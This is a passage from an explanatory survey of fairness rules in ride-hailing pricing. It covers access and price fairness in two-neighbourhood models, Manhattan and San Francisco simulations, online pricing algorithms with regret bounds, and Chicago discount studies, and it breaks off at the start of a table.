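*q*ᵢΠᵢ = λᵢΠᵢ/Λᵢ = *g*/Λᵢ.

Access at each location is the common flow divided by the number of potential customers there. The gap in access is

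|1/Λ₁ − 1/Λ₂| × *g*.

Fares affect this gap only through *g*, so requiring the platform to remove a fraction α of the gap is the same as requiring it to cut trips by at least a fraction α.

The platform then looks for the most profitable way to run fewer trips. With linear demand and positive fares, this is to multiply both demand rates by 1 − α, which multiplies trips by the same number and leaves availability unchanged. At α = 0.2, the platform raises both fares until 20 per cent fewer people at each location are willing to pay. The average gain per rider also falls by 20 per cent, because riders pay more of their valuation in fares. Consumer surplus at each location therefore falls by 36 per cent, to 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 of its previous level.

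The two neighbourhoods from the earlier examples illustrate this. Valuations again run from $0 to $10 in the poorer one and from $0 to $20 in the richer one. Suppose 20 potential customers an hour appear in the poorer neighbourhood and 10 in the richer one. A single vehicle serves both, so *g* = λ₁λ₂/(λ₁ + λ₂). All dollar amounts except fares are per hour.

| α | Fares (poorer, richer) | Trips an hour each way | Access (poorer, richer) | Revenue | Consumer surplus | Social welfare |
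|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $5, $10 | 3.33 | 16.7%, 33.3% | $50.00 | $25.00 | $75.00 |
| 0.2 | $6, $12 | 2.67 | 13.3%, 26.7% | $48.00 | $16.00 | $64.00 |
| 0.5 | $7.50, $15 | 1.67 | 8.3%, 16.7% | $37.50 | $6.25 | $43.75 |
| 1 | $10, $20 | 0 | 0%, 0% | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Full equality requires the platform to shut down. Under partial equality, passengers lose much more than the platform, whose revenue falls by only 4 per cent at α = 0.2.

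The platform cannot raise access in the poorer neighbourhood without also raising it in the richer one. Each extra trip out of the poorer neighbourhood requires a return trip from the richer one, where half as many people want a ride, so access there rises by twice as much. Access in the richer neighbourhood is therefore double that in the poorer one, whatever the fares. A ratio such as Saxena and colleagues' Relative Rideability would stay at 0.5, and no pricing rule could raise it to four-fifths.

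The poorer neighbourhood has lower access only because more people there want to travel, not because incomes are lower. If potential demand were equal in both places, access would be equal too, no matter how much the fares differed.

A larger fleet would improve access in both neighbourhoods but make the platform look less fair. With ten vehicles and the original fares of $5 and $10, nearly 5 trips an hour would run each way. Access would rise to about 25 per cent in the poorer neighbourhood and 50 per cent in the richer one, widening the gap from 17 to 25 percentage points.

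### Other demand curves and longer trips

Elmachtoub and Kim prove that access fairness harms both locations for any number of vehicles, whether demand is linear or exponential. The harm is smaller with exponential demand because the average surplus per rider does not depend on the fare, so total surplus falls only in proportion to trips. At α = 0.2, it falls by 20 per cent, compared with 36 per cent with linear demand.

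The pattern also changes if the platform was offering free rides at one location, which can be profitable when those rides return vehicles to a place where they earn much more. Under a mild access rule, the platform keeps those rides free and raises only the other fare. People at the location with free rides still lose, because fewer vehicles return there.

The harm is greater when trips take time. Cutting demand leaves the vehicle idle more often, which makes it easier to find. The platform therefore has to discourage even more customers to reach the same number of trips. Elmachtoub and Kim prove for a single vehicle and linear demand that surplus then falls by more than 36 per cent at α = 0.2, if both fares were initially positive.

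### When price fairness helps both neighbourhoods

Price fairness doesn't necessarily reduce the number of trips. In the example, removing a fifth of the $5 price gap would bring fares to about $5.32 and $9.32. Trips would rise by 2 per cent, revenue would fall by 0.4 per cent and consumer surplus would rise by 4 per cent. But surplus would fall by about 5 per cent in the poorer neighbourhood and rise by 9 per cent in the richer one. The gap in access would grow slightly, because access rises with trips, and faster in the richer neighbourhood.

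Elmachtoub and Kim work out who gains from a small amount of price fairness when there is one vehicle and demand is linear. As before, *b* is the highest valuation, and the subscripts 1 and 2 mark the poorer and richer locations.

| Before the rule | Surplus, poorer location | Surplus, richer location | Social welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rides from the poorer location are free | Rises | Rises | Rises |
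| Richer location pays more, and *b*₂/*b*₁ > Λ₂/Λ₁ | Falls | Rises | Rises |
| Richer location pays more, and *b*₂/*b*₁ < Λ₂/Λ₁ | Falls | Rises | Falls |
| Poorer location pays more | Rises | Falls | Falls |

The second and third rows apply when both fares are positive. The case in the last row can occur when the richer location has few customers. The platform then discounts rides from there to get vehicles back to the larger market.

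With linear demand, both locations gain only in the first case, which requires

√(*b*₂/*b*₁) − √(*b*₁/*b*₂) > 2√(Λ₁/Λ₂).

If the highest valuation in the richer location is twice that in the poorer one, the richer location must have more than eight times as many potential customers. If the highest valuation is four times as high, about 1.8 times as many customers are enough.

Suppose the poorer location has 10 potential customers an hour and a highest valuation of $6, while the richer one has 30 an hour and a highest valuation of $30. The platform's best fares are zero in the poorer location and $20 in the richer one. At α = 0.2, it keeps the free rides and cuts the other fare to $16. More people then travel from the richer location to the poorer one, and availability in the poorer one rises from 50 to 58 per cent. Surplus there rises by 17 per cent, even though the fare hasn't changed. Surplus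 in the richer location rises by 63 per cent, and the platform's revenue falls by 7 per cent.

Exponential demand makes it far more likely that both locations gain. Surplus at each location is proportional to the number of trips, so the two locations always gain or lose together. Elmachtoub and Kim prove that both gain from a little price fairness whenever the location with the higher average valuation also has the higher fare. If its average valuation is twice as high, this condition holds as long as it has at least about a quarter as many potential customers as the other location. A regulator would therefore need to know the shape of demand, as well as its size, to predict whether the poorer neighbourhood would benefit.

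### Moving empty vehicles

Vehicle flows have to be equal, but passenger flows do not, because a platform can drive a car back empty or carry bicycles back on a truck. The argument against access fairness, however, depends on equal passenger flows. Elmachtoub and Kim add empty trips, each with a cost, to the one-vehicle model.

If the platform would not otherwise move empty vehicles, a mild access rule again raises fares and lowers access at both locations. Once the rule is strict enough, sending empty vehicles to the worse-served location costs less than turning away more customers. As the rule tightens further, fares stay the same, while access rises at the worse-served location and falls at the better-served one.

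In the example, if an empty trip costs $4, the platform starts moving the vehicle empty at α = 0.1. By then, fares have risen to $5.50 and $11, and access in the poorer neighbourhood has fallen from 16.7 to 15 per cent. Access there recovers at α = 0.3, but consumer surplus doesn't recover until α is about 0.52, because fares are higher than before. At full equality, access is 22.5 per cent in both neighbourhoods. Compared with no rule, surplus is 22 per cent higher in the poorer neighbourhood and 39 per cent lower in the richer one, and the platform's revenue after the cost of empty trips is 19 per cent lower.

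This reverses the earlier advice to stop well short of full equality. Here a strict access rule would help the poorer neighbourhood, but a cautious one would harm it. Social welfare still falls by 19 per cent at full equality, so the strict rule is justified only if access in the poorer neighbourhood matters more than total welfare.

A platform may also profit from serving only one of the two locations, returning the vehicle there empty after every trip. Under a mild fairness rule, it narrows the gap by raising the fare at the location it serves. It starts to offer rides at the other location only when the rule is stricter than a certain threshold.

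### Three locations or more

With more locations, the platform can also comply by discouraging trips on one route and using the vehicles to carry passengers on another. Elmachtoub and Kim calculated the best fares for ten vehicles and three locations. In their examples, access fairness raised surplus on some routes but lowered total surplus and welfare.

A rule that requires equal access on every route can shut down the service unless the platform can move empty vehicles. When access is *A* on every route, the number of passengers leaving a location is *A* times the number who want to leave, and the number arriving is *A* times the number who want to come. If those two groups differ in size at any location, the flows can balance only if *A* is zero. In the three-location examples, service fell sharply towards zero from α = 0.4 with linear demand and 0.3 with exponential demand.

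A rule that compares average access by origin avoids this, because low access on one route can offset high access on another. But averages can weaken a price rule. In one example, the platform complied with a rule on average fares by raising the fare on one route above what anyone would pay. Nobody took that trip, but its fare still counted in the average for its origin. A regulator could prevent this by counting only fares that some passengers accept, though the platform would then have less reason to keep serving expensive routes.

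Finding the best fares for a whole city is hard even without a fairness rule, because vehicle availability at each location depends on the fares at all of them. Following *Pricing and Optimization in Shared Vehicle Systems* (Banerjee and two co-authors, 2016), Elmachtoub and Kim model the fleet as a closed queueing network, in which a fixed number of vehicles circulate between locations. For access fairness, they solve an easier problem. They treat vehicles as always available, but require the flows of vehicles into and out of each location to balance and limit the number of vehicles in motion to the fleet size. A computer can solve this version reliably.

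When the platform uses the resulting fares with a real fleet, availability is the same everywhere, and revenue is at least

*K*/(*K* + *N* − 1 + *D*)

of the most it could earn under the rule. *N* is the number of locations and *D* is the number of vehicles that would be in motion if every potential customer got a ride. With ten locations and trips so short that *D* is negligible, this guarantees 92 per cent of the best revenue for 100 vehicles and 99 per cent for 1,000.

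The method for price fairness is simpler and has no such guarantee. It starts from the most profitable fares and sets a band as wide as the rule allows. It then slides the band from the lowest fares to the highest, moving fares outside the band to its nearest edge at each position, and keeps the position that earns the most.

### Ten neighbourhoods in Manhattan

Elmachtoub and Kim applied these methods to Manhattan, which they divided into ten neighbourhoods with 90 routes between them. According to their published code, the data come from New York's records of taxi and for-hire trips. They assumed a fleet of 3,680 vehicles for 6 to 8 p.m. on 3 March 2023. The table shows each outcome as a change from the unconstrained optimum. The access rule compares neighbourhoods' average access by origin, while the price rule compares fares per mile on every route.

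| α | Access rule: revenue | Access rule: consumer surplus | Access rule: social welfare | Price rule: revenue | Price rule: consumer surplus | Price rule: social welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −0.1% | +0.2% | 0.0% | −1.4% | −2.2% | −1.6% |
| 0.4 | −0.5% | +1.1% | −0.1% | −7.0% | −10.2% | −7.9% |
| 0.6 | −0.9% | +1.1% | −0.3% | −16.8% | −20.6% | −17.9% |
| 0.8 | −1.4% | +0.2% | −0.9% | −31.3% | −26.8% | −30.1% |
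| 1.0 | −2.4% | −1.1% | −2.0% | −41.5% | −9.2% | −32.6% |

Access fairness costs less revenue here and doesn't require a shutdown. At low fairness levels, most neighbourhoods gained a little surplus. The Lower East Side and SoHo, which started with the best access, were among the few that lost. At higher levels, midtown and the Financial District gained most because their access had been low. The theorem that everyone loses is therefore a poor guide to a network with many routes.

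But the gains are uncertain, because the calculated optimum may be off by up to 5 per cent, which is more than any effect of the access rule in the table. The gap between the best- and worst-served neighbourhoods that evening was also only about 0.2, so the rule had little to correct. From 7 to 9 a.m., when the gap was about 0.5, revenue and welfare also fell with α.

The table also exaggerates the difference between the two rules. The price rule equalises 90 separate fares per mile, while the other equalises ten averages, so the price rule is much stricter at the same α. The method for price fairness can also miss better fares, so the 41 per cent loss of revenue may be an overestimate. When Elmachtoub and Kim tested the method on three locations, it came close to the best possible revenue, particularly at low fairness levels, but was less accurate for consumer surplus.

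As in the earlier examples, equal prices hurt the places that had the lowest fares. Upper Manhattan lost surplus both because its fares per mile rose and because fewer vehicles were available there. Midtown and most of Lower Manhattan gained.

The demand estimates are a further weakness. Elmachtoub and Kim fitted demand curves to the fares per mile that passengers paid. Like the records behind the audits, these data omit refused fares and passengers' valuations. On one of the 90 routes, the morning estimate implies that more people ride as the fare rises. Logistic demand, in which the willingness to ride drops fastest in a middle range of fares, had less than a quarter of the average error of the uniform or exponential valuations behind the two-location theorems. This is another reason not to apply those theorems directly to Manhattan.

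### A floor on access, and who pays for it

A regulator could also ignore the gap and set a minimum level of access, like the Rawlsian floor described earlier for market share. In the two-neighbourhood example, suppose the platform must raise access in the poorer neighbourhood from 16.7 to 20 per cent. It has to run more trips, so it cuts the fares to $4 and $8. Revenue falls to $48 an hour, as it did when the platform removed a fifth of the access gap. But consumer surplus rises from $25 to $36, whereas it fell to $16 when the gap was reduced, and social welfare rises from $75 to $84. The gap in access widens from 17 to 20 percentage points.

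Fairness is so harmful in this model because it is measured by the gap between the neighbourhoods rather than by how well the worst-off one does. A rule that limits the gap costs the platform the same as a floor for the worst-off neighbourhood, but passengers in both neighbourhoods prefer the floor.

The platform still needs enough vehicles to meet an access floor. If each trip took six minutes, a single vehicle would spend so much time on the road that access in the poorer neighbourhood would be only 14 per cent even with free rides, short of a 20 per cent floor. The platform would have to buy another vehicle, and might prefer to leave the city instead.

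A city could pay for the extra service instead. In the original example, with instant trips, a subsidy of $3 per trip would lead the platform to choose fares of $4 and $8 by itself. The subsidy would cost the city $24 an hour, because it would also cover trips people were already taking. Passengers would gain $11 and the platform $22. A floor achieves the same fares and costs the platform $2 an hour and the city nothing, provided the platform earns enough to stay in business.

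Some services don't earn enough from fares to keep running, as Harold and Rodier's (2025) policy brief, *Fares Alone Will Not Sustain the Long-Term Operations of Electric Vehicle Carsharing*, argues for underserved communities. An operator that already loses money in a neighbourhood cannot cut its fares or add vehicles there without outside funding, so a floor without a subsidy could end the service.

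### Minimum service for a driverless fleet

Gao and Li (2023), in *Regulating For-Hire Autonomous Vehicles for An Equitable Multimodal Transportation Network*, study a minimum service level in a model of San Francisco. A profit-maximising platform runs a driverless fleet, setting fares for each zone and deciding where idle vehicles wait. A public transit agency sets its own fares and frequencies to attract as many riders as its budget allows. Passengers in three income classes choose between a driverless car, transit, a combination of the two, or another way to travel, such as walking or driving. Gao and Li look for an equilibrium in which neither the platform nor the agency can do better by changing its own plans.

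In this model, the average wait in a zone is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of idle vehicles there. If four idle vehicles produce a ten-minute wait, a five-minute wait requires 16. The platform can spread the cost of idle vehicles over many passengers in a busy zone but only a few in a quiet one, so it concentrates vehicles in the city centre.

Cheaper vehicles widen the gap in service between the centre and the rest of the city. As the hourly cost of a driverless car falls, the platform lowers its fares and expands its fleet. The number of waiting vehicles rises everywhere, but most in the centre. The gap between income classes widens too. More than half of low-income travellers use transit, and few of them switch to driverless cars, which remain expensive compared with transit in the outlying zones where many of them live. Once driverless cars cost less than about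 $36 an hour, they also start to draw riders away from transit as a whole.

Gao and Li measure these gaps with the Theil index, which is zero when everyone has the same access and rises with inequality. Access here means the benefit a traveller can expect from the best available way to travel, so it is broader than the chance of getting a ride. Gao and Li split the index into spatial inequality, which is between zones within each income class, and social inequality, which is between the classes.

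They find that a higher minimum service level reduces spatial inequality but increases social inequality. The platform has to serve outlying zones better than it would choose to, which usually means more idle vehicles and shorter waits there. This reduces its profit unless the transit agency's response offsets the loss. Fares in those zones need not fall, because shorter waits make a ride worth more to passengers who value their time.

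High-income passengers value their time most. Gao and Li's settings imply that they would pay 16 times as much as low-income passengers to avoid a minute of waiting. High-income residents of an outlying zone are also more likely to use the service. They therefore gain most from the rule, although Gao and Li assume that they make up only 10 per cent of travellers there, compared with 40 per cent for the low-income class. Low-income residents may still gain, since the gap between the classes can widen without making anyone worse off.

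Part of this result comes from how Gao and Li measure benefits. They don't measure them in dollars, because that would favour people with more money to spend. But in their units, a minute less of waiting still counts four times as much for a high-income passenger as for a low-income one, while a dollar off the fare counts four times as much for the low-income passenger. A minimum service level that also capped fares in outlying zones might therefore do more for poorer residents.

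Gao and Li also consider a tax on ride-hailing that pays for better transit. The tax improves access for low-income households in underserved areas, and at some levels it reduces both kinds of inequality and raises transit ridership. The platform's passengers would pay part of the tax through higher fares, but most low-income travellers in the model do not use the platform.

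## Algorithms that learn demand while keeping prices fair

In most of the models so far, including Gao and Li's, the seller knows how customers will respond to any price. A real platform has to find out by trying prices and watching who accepts them. If a fairness rule applies from the first day, it also restricts which prices the platform can try. Elmachtoub and colleagues apply fairness rules using demand estimated from past sales, whereas the algorithms in this section also choose which prices to test.

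Researchers measure the cost of learning as regret, which is the revenue a platform loses, over all its customers, compared with the best fair policy it could have used had it known demand from the start. When each sale has a cost, regret is measured in profit instead. In the two-neighbourhood example with a cost of $4 a ride and α = 0.4, the best fair fares are $7.67 and $10.67, which earn $3.97 for each pair of residents. A platform that charges $7 and $10 while it is still learning earns $3.90, so its regret is 7 cents a pair. Without the fairness constraint, the platform could earn $4.10 a pair. Regret does not include this further 13-cent difference, which is the cost of fairness.

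Without a fairness rule, the regret of the best algorithms typically grows as √T, where T is the number of customers. Under some rules it grows as T^(2/3) or T^(4/5). For a million customers, ignoring constants, regret is 1,000 units at √T, 10,000 at T^(2/3) and about 63,000 at T^(4/5), where a unit is roughly the most that one sale can bring in. Regret per customer falls as customers increase at all three rates, but a tenfold increase cuts it by 68 per cent at √T and by only 37 per cent at T^(4/5).

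### Learning how large a gap the rule allows

*Fairness-aware Online Price Discrimination with Nonparametric Demand Models*, by Chen, Lyu, Zhang and Zhou, applies Cohen and colleagues' price-fairness rule to a seller that does not know the shape of demand in either of two customer groups. The rule limits the price difference between the groups to a fraction 1 − α of the gap between the best prices without the rule. The seller does not know those prices at first, so it does not know how large a difference is allowed. The paper's algorithm has three phases.

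In the first phase, the algorithm searches for the price that would earn the most from each group if there were no fairness constraint. Suppose fares can run from $4 to $16. The algorithm divides this range into thirds and tests $8 and $12, charging both neighbourhoods the same fare in each test. In the poorer neighbourhood $8 earns more, so the best fare there cannot be above $12, and the algorithm discards the top third of the range. In the richer neighbourhood $12 earns more, so the algorithm discards the bottom third. It repeats this until the range left for each neighbourhood is narrow, which takes about T^(4/5) customers. These tests satisfy price fairness, but nobody in the poorer neighbourhood rides while the fare is $12.

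In the second phase, the algorithm estimates the unconstrained gap, subtracts a safety margin and multiplies the result by 1 − α to get the permitted gap. Chen, Lyu and colleagues prove that the best fair prices use the whole permitted gap, so the algorithm only has to find the right price level. If the permitted gap is $3, it might try $6 and $9, then $7 and $10, then $8 and $11. Testing these pairs takes about T^(3/5) customers. In the third phase, the algorithm uses the pair that earned the most for all remaining customers. The probability that the gap ever breaks the rule shrinks as T grows.

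The first phase is slow because profit barely changes near the best price. In the poorer neighbourhood, a fare of $7 earns 2.5 cents more per resident than $7.50. The platform would have to offer each fare to about 6,700 residents before this difference was as large as the typical random error. It would need about 100,000 residents at each fare to tell $7 from $7.25. In general, halving the error in the price takes about 16 times as many customers, so after *n* customers that error is proportional to *n*^(−1/4).

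A seller without a fairness rule loses little from such errors. If its fare in the poorer neighbourhood is 10 cents away from the best one, it loses 0.1 cents per resident. A seller under the rule loses more when it underestimates the permitted gap between fares, because it would profit from a gap even wider than the rule allows. If it believes the limit is $2.90 instead of $3, it loses 1.4 cents per pair. For small errors, this loss is proportional to the error, whereas the loss without a rule is proportional to the square of the error.

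These two facts produce the T^(4/5) rate. If the seller tests prices on *n* customers, it loses a roughly constant amount on each of them and an amount proportional to *n*^(−1/4) on each later customer. Total regret is therefore about

*n* + T × *n*^(−1/4).

A longer test raises the first term and lowers the second. The best compromise makes them equal, at *n* = T^(4/5).

Chen, Lyu and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can achieve a better rate in every market. They construct two markets in which demand differs only slightly, and only at low prices for one group. The markets have different unconstrained best prices and therefore different permitted price gaps. A seller can tell which market it is in only by charging those low prices, which earn much less than the best fair ones.

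A seller can learn faster if the fairness rule does not depend on the seller's unconstrained prices. When α = 1, the permitted gap is zero regardless of demand, and regret can grow as slowly as √T. With a fixed dollar limit, a simple method achieves regret of order T^(2/3), and Chen, Lyu and colleagues think √T may be possible. Cohen, Miao and Wang, whom they cite, achieved √T under a dollar limit by assuming a particular form of demand. Chen, Lyu and colleagues defend the relative rule by arguing that one value of α can apply to every product, while a dollar limit has to be set separately for each product.

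Regret compares what a platform earns with the most it could earn under the same fairness rule, so it leaves out differences in earnings between rules. In the example, equal fares earn at most $3.27 a pair, 70 cents less than the best fares at α = 0.4, and learning more about demand does not reduce that gap.

The constants can also matter more than the growth rates. In the simplest case, with valuations spread evenly between $0 and $1 and no cost, the algorithm's formula for the length of each price test gives about 5.4 million selling periods when T is a million, so the seller would run out of customers during the first test. The paper's simulations, which cover 100,000 to a million periods, presumably used much shorter tests. In them, the algorithm's regret grew at about the predicted rate or more slowly. Under lenient fairness rules, methods that charged both groups the same price had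 regret that grew almost in proportion to T, because no single price can earn as much as the best fair pair of prices.

Demand fairness is harder to maintain during learning, because the seller does not know what market share each price will produce. Even testing equal fares can break the rule. A fare of $8 in both neighbourhoods produces market shares of 0.20 and 0.60, a gap four times as large as at the unconstrained fares. Chen, Lyu and colleagues therefore replace the limit with a penalty for exceeding it. Their algorithm records each group's purchases at a series of common prices, then calculates profit minus the penalty for every pair of prices. Regret, including the penalty, again grows as T^(4/5), but the algorithm does not guarantee fairness for early customers.

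### Fair offers and fair purchases

Xu, Qiao and Wang show that a seller choosing from a fixed list of prices can learn at the √T rate under two fairness rules at once if both require exact equality. Their "doubly fair" pricing requires two groups to have the same average offered price and the same average accepted price.

Their example has three possible prices, $0.625, $0.70 and $1. Group 1 contains 30 per cent of customers, who accept these prices with probabilities of 60, 50 and 50 per cent. Group 2 contains the other 70 per cent, who accept with probabilities of 80, 80 and 50 per cent.

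| Pricing policy | Price for group 1 | Price for group 2 | Revenue per customer | Share who buy (group 1, group 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best price for each group | $1 | $0.70 | $0.542 | 50%, 80% |
| Best single price | $1 | $1 | $0.500 | 50%, 50% |
| Best doubly fair lottery | $0.625 (69% of offers) or $1 (31%) | $0.70 (86% of offers) or $1 (14%) | $0.510 | 57%, 76% |

Under the lottery, the average offer is about 74 cents in both groups and the average accepted price is about 73 cents. The lottery recovers a quarter of the revenue the seller loses by moving from separate prices to a single one. More people in both groups buy than at the single price of $1, but the groups' market shares, which were equal before, now differ by 19 percentage points. A regulator concerned with access might therefore prefer a different lottery.

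To learn the best pair of lotteries, the algorithm starts with every pair whose average offers are equal. It tests a small selection of pairs that covers all the useful prices, estimates how often each group accepts each price, and discards pairs that clearly earn too little or produce unequal accepted prices. It then repeats this with twice as many customers.

The seller controls the offers, so their averages are equal from the start. Average accepted prices also depend on customers' unknown responses, so they differ while the seller is learning. Summed over T customers, this difference grows as √T, and Xu, Qiao and Wang prove that no algorithm with regret of order √T and equal average offers can make it grow more slowly. For a million customers, the average difference is about 0.001 times the highest price, again ignoring constants.

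The method suits a short list of prices better than the continuous range of fares in ride-hailing. The upper bound on its regret rises with the number of prices, and searching all the lotteries could take time that grows exponentially with that number.

### Similar prices for similar customers

Ride-hailing apps know more about a passenger than a neighbourhood. Chen, Simchi-Levi and Wang (2023), in *Utility Fairness in Contextual Dynamic Pricing with Demand Learning*, study a seller that sets prices from many characteristics. It combines them into one number, baseline utility *u*, which measures how attractive the product is to a customer before considering the price. The fairness rule limits how fast prices can rise with this number:

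|price for customer 1 − price for customer 2| ≤ δ |*u*₁ − *u*₂|.

Two customers with the same baseline utility must see the same price, even if they differ in every other way. A smaller δ makes the rule stricter.

With linear demand and no cost per sale, the unconstrained best price rises in a straight line with utility, and the rule makes that line flatter. If α is the fraction by which it reduces the slope, the paper's formula for the cost of fairness becomes

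α² × (variance of *u*) ÷ (average of *u*²).

If the standard deviation of utility is half its average, charging everyone the same price costs 20 per cent of revenue, and halving the slope costs 5 per cent. The cost grows with the square of α, as it does for price fairness between two groups.

This rule can still allow large price differences between neighbourhoods. Residents without a bus may have a high baseline utility for a ride because they have no alternative, and the rule lets the platform charge them more. It prevents a company from singling out one characteristic, but still lets it charge more based on willingness to pay.

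Regret grows as T^(2/3) under this rule because charging good prices gives the seller poor data for learning demand. The best fair price is a linear function of the customer's utility, so the two always move together. When fewer people buy, the seller cannot tell whether a higher price or a difference between customers is responsible. To separate the two effects, it has to charge prices it knows are not the best.

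The algorithm offers each of the first T^(2/3) customers, where T is the total number of customers, either the lowest or the highest price at random. It then estimates how demand depends on price and on each characteristic, and reduces the permitted slope slightly in case the estimates are wrong. Finally, it tests different starting prices, adding the permitted amount for each customer's utility. For a million customers, it would experiment on the first 10,000 and then compare 100 starting prices.

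The fairness rule compares customers only under the policy in force at a given moment, so the algorithm counts as fair even though, during the experiment, one customer can see the lowest price and an identical customer arriving a minute later can see the highest. In simulations with up to about a million customers, regret grew as T^0.72, slightly faster than the theory predicts.

### Customers who misstate their group

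Prices that differ by group give people a reason to misstate their group. *Fairness-aware Contextual Dynamic Pricing with Strategic Buyers* (Liu and Sun, 2025) describes minority homeowners who asked friends from the majority group to stand in for them at property appraisals. Passengers can similarly walk across a neighbourhood boundary before they request a ride.

In Liu and Sun's model, customers in the group with the higher price pretend to belong to the other group if they expect the saving to be worth the trouble. Suppose richer residents can get the poorer neighbourhood's fare by taking a walk that they would pay $2 to avoid. If the fares were $7.67 and $10.67, everyone from the richer neighbourhood who still wanted a ride would walk, and the platform would earn $2.75 a pair, less than it would from equal fares. If the fares were about $8 and $10, with a gap just under $2, nobody would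 walk and the platform would earn $3.80 a pair. The platform therefore has a reason to narrow its price gap even without a regulator.

Liu and Sun's algorithm first offers randomly drawn prices, without regard to group, to a number of customers proportional to √T. Nobody gains by lying about their group at this stage, so the seller can learn each group's true demand. The algorithm then charges the groups different prices but keeps the gap below the cost of pretending to belong to another group. It publishes past prices throughout so that customers can estimate the gap themselves.

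Regret grows as √T + H(T), where H(T) reflects how often customers misjudge the gap. If customers learn the gap well enough, regret grows as √T, which Liu and Sun prove is the best possible rate. The seller learns faster here than under the relative price rule because it knows the limit in dollars and assumes that demand is linear. After *n* test customers, its errors cost only about 1/*n* per later customer, so total regret is about *n* + T/*n*, which is smallest at *n* = √T. But if customers wrongly believe that the gap is large and always misstate their group, regret can grow in proportion to T. Publishing prices can therefore benefit a seller whose gap is small.

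Liu and Sun tested the algorithm on demand estimated from 480,776 US mortgages, treating the interest rate as the price. After 10,000 simulated borrowers, regret was on average 30.71 per cent lower than when borrowers did not learn the gap and always acted strategically. The seller limited the gap in both cases, so this comparison mainly shows the effect of an assumption about borrowers. Liu and Sun also assumed a cost of pretending that was 0.01 percentage points above the permitted gap. The result therefore provides little evidence about how often real borrowers misstate their group or what that costs lenders.

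### Enforcing a limit at every moment

An algorithm that is fair on average can still shut many people out during an evening rush. *Robust Dynamic Pricing and Admission Control with Fairness Guarantees*, which models the virtual queue described earlier, proposes a controller that enforces its fairness limit continuously. The design assumes that each user type's response to price is known, but the number of users of each type waiting is not. The controller does not run experiments to learn demand.

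The controller sets a price and an admission rate, which is how quickly people move from the virtual queue into service. It searches for the combination that earns the most revenue without exceeding the service's capacity or a limit on the unfairness index. This index is the number of people who drop out divided by the number who arrive, averaged over a recent period.

The controller can observe how many people arrive, wait and drop out in total. It chooses a price and an admission rate that would respect both limits for every mix of user types that fits these totals. The guarantee holds as long as such a price and rate exist.

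Under this limit, the best price can fall when demand is heavy. In the paper's simulations, each dollar of the price makes 5 per cent of the waiting price-sensitive users drop out per minute. Suppose 10 people arrive each minute and the limit on the index is 0.4, so at most 4 may drop out per minute. If 8 price-sensitive users are waiting, a price of $10 drives away 4 a minute, the most allowed. If the service is full and the number waiting rises to 16, the same price would drive away 8 a minute, so the controller has to cut it to $5.

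In the simulations, the controller charged high prices while demand was light and cut them sharply once the service approached capacity. A conventional surge formula kept raising the price and broke the fairness limit. But the controller's lower price did not add capacity, so the queue grew. The index does not count people still waiting, however long they have waited.

The index also does not compare groups. In the heavy-demand simulation, 7 price-sensitive users and 4 insensitive ones arrived per unit of time on average, and only the price-sensitive ones dropped out. A limit of 0.6 allows 6.6 dropouts, or 94 per cent of the price-sensitive users. At that limit, the controller earned more than the surge formula. At a limit of 0.2, which allows about 31 per cent of them to drop out, it earned the least of the three settings tested. The surge formula was not designed to maximise revenue in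 this model, so the higher revenue at 0.6 does not mean that a fairness limit costs no revenue.

### Drivers, competitors and the choice of rule

The controller takes service capacity as given, but in ride-hailing capacity depends partly on drivers' pay. If pay falls with the fare, a price cut during a rush may lead drivers to stop working just when passengers need them. The platform could keep pay high while cutting fares, but it would have to cover the difference. Chen, Lyu and colleagues leave out supply limits. An algorithm like theirs could underestimate demand when cars are scarce if it counted only completed rides.

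The regret guarantees also assume demand stays the same while the seller learns. Suppose instead demand changes after every 10,000 customers and the algorithm has to restart each time. Over a million customers, regret would rise from about 63,000 units to 158,000 at the T^(4/5) rate, and from 1,000 to 10,000 at the √T rate.

A competitor's price change could shift demand in this way, but all these algorithms are designed for a single seller. *Balancing Profit and Fairness in Risk-Based Pricing Markets* (2025) studies competing firms and a regulator that adjusts their incentives so that they voluntarily choose fairer prices. Researchers also study more complicated markets in simulations, using reinforcement learning, in which software improves its decisions by trial and error.

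Low regret is useful only if the fairness rule that defines it is a good one. In the two-neighbourhood example, an algorithm that learns the best fares under price fairness at α = 0.4 more quickly also raises the poorer neighbourhood's fare from $7 to $7.67 sooner. *Repeated Bilateral Trade* (2026) studies a platform that sets prices for trades between buyers and sellers. With its method, the platform could collect data and see what each fairness level would cost before choosing one, but it would still have to decide in advance what kind of fairness to measure.

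## Simulations of fair pricing on trip records

Researchers can test a fairness rule without imposing it on a city by taking records of past trips, changing the fares and calculating who would still ride. Elmachtoub and Kim did this for Manhattan by solving for the most profitable fares under each fairness rule. Other simulations test particular discounts or penalties, or train software by trial and error to set fares.

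Trip records don't include how many passengers would accept a different fare or how many drivers would be available to serve them. Both largely determine what a fairness rule costs in revenue, so every simulation has to estimate or assume them.

### Discounts in Chicago

Saxena and colleagues simulated lower fares for trips that begin or end in Chicago's economically disconnected areas. The city's records contain about 5.07 million such trips from January to October 2021, excluding shared rides. The figures below come from the January 2023 preprint, which is marked as not final. The journal *AI and Ethics* published a version in 2024.

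Saxena and colleagues needed the price elasticity to predict ridership at lower fares, and they estimated it from inferred surges. They inferred the surges with RANSAC, which fits a line to each of many small random samples of the data and keeps the line that has the most points near it. They treated trips near the line as ordinary and outliers as surges. However, an unusual fare can have causes other than a surge, and they had no true surge levels to check against.

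The method for measuring elasticity comes from a 2016 study by Peter Cohen and four co-authors, who had Uber's own data. If Uber's software calculates a surge level of 1.449, the app rounds it down and charges 1.4 times the base fare. At 1.451, it rounds up and charges 1.5 times. Conditions on the street are almost identical, but the second fare is 7 per cent higher. Suppose 60 per cent of requests become trips just below the threshold and 57 per cent just above it. The 7 per cent price increase has then cut rides by 5 per cent, so the elasticity is about −0.7.

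Chicago's trip records are poorly suited to this method, so the elasticities it produces from them are closer to assumptions than to measurements. The method requires refused quotes, which the records omit, and the surge level before rounding, which can't be recovered because the fare reflects only the rounded level. The city also rounds fares to the nearest $2.50, which can hide a surge step of 0.1, since that step changes a $10 fare by only $1.

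Saxena and colleagues used the trip records to test two discount rules. FairRide fits a regression to trips in the disadvantaged areas alone and charges the fare it predicts, so the discount varies from trip to trip. FixedFairRide takes the same percentage off every trip in those areas, using the percentage that produces the most rides, subject to a minimum fare that keeps trips worthwhile for drivers. The table shows FixedFairRide with a $12 minimum and, for comparison, a simple $5 discount.

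| Pricing | Rides in disadvantaged areas | Change | Relative Rideability |
|---|---|---|---|
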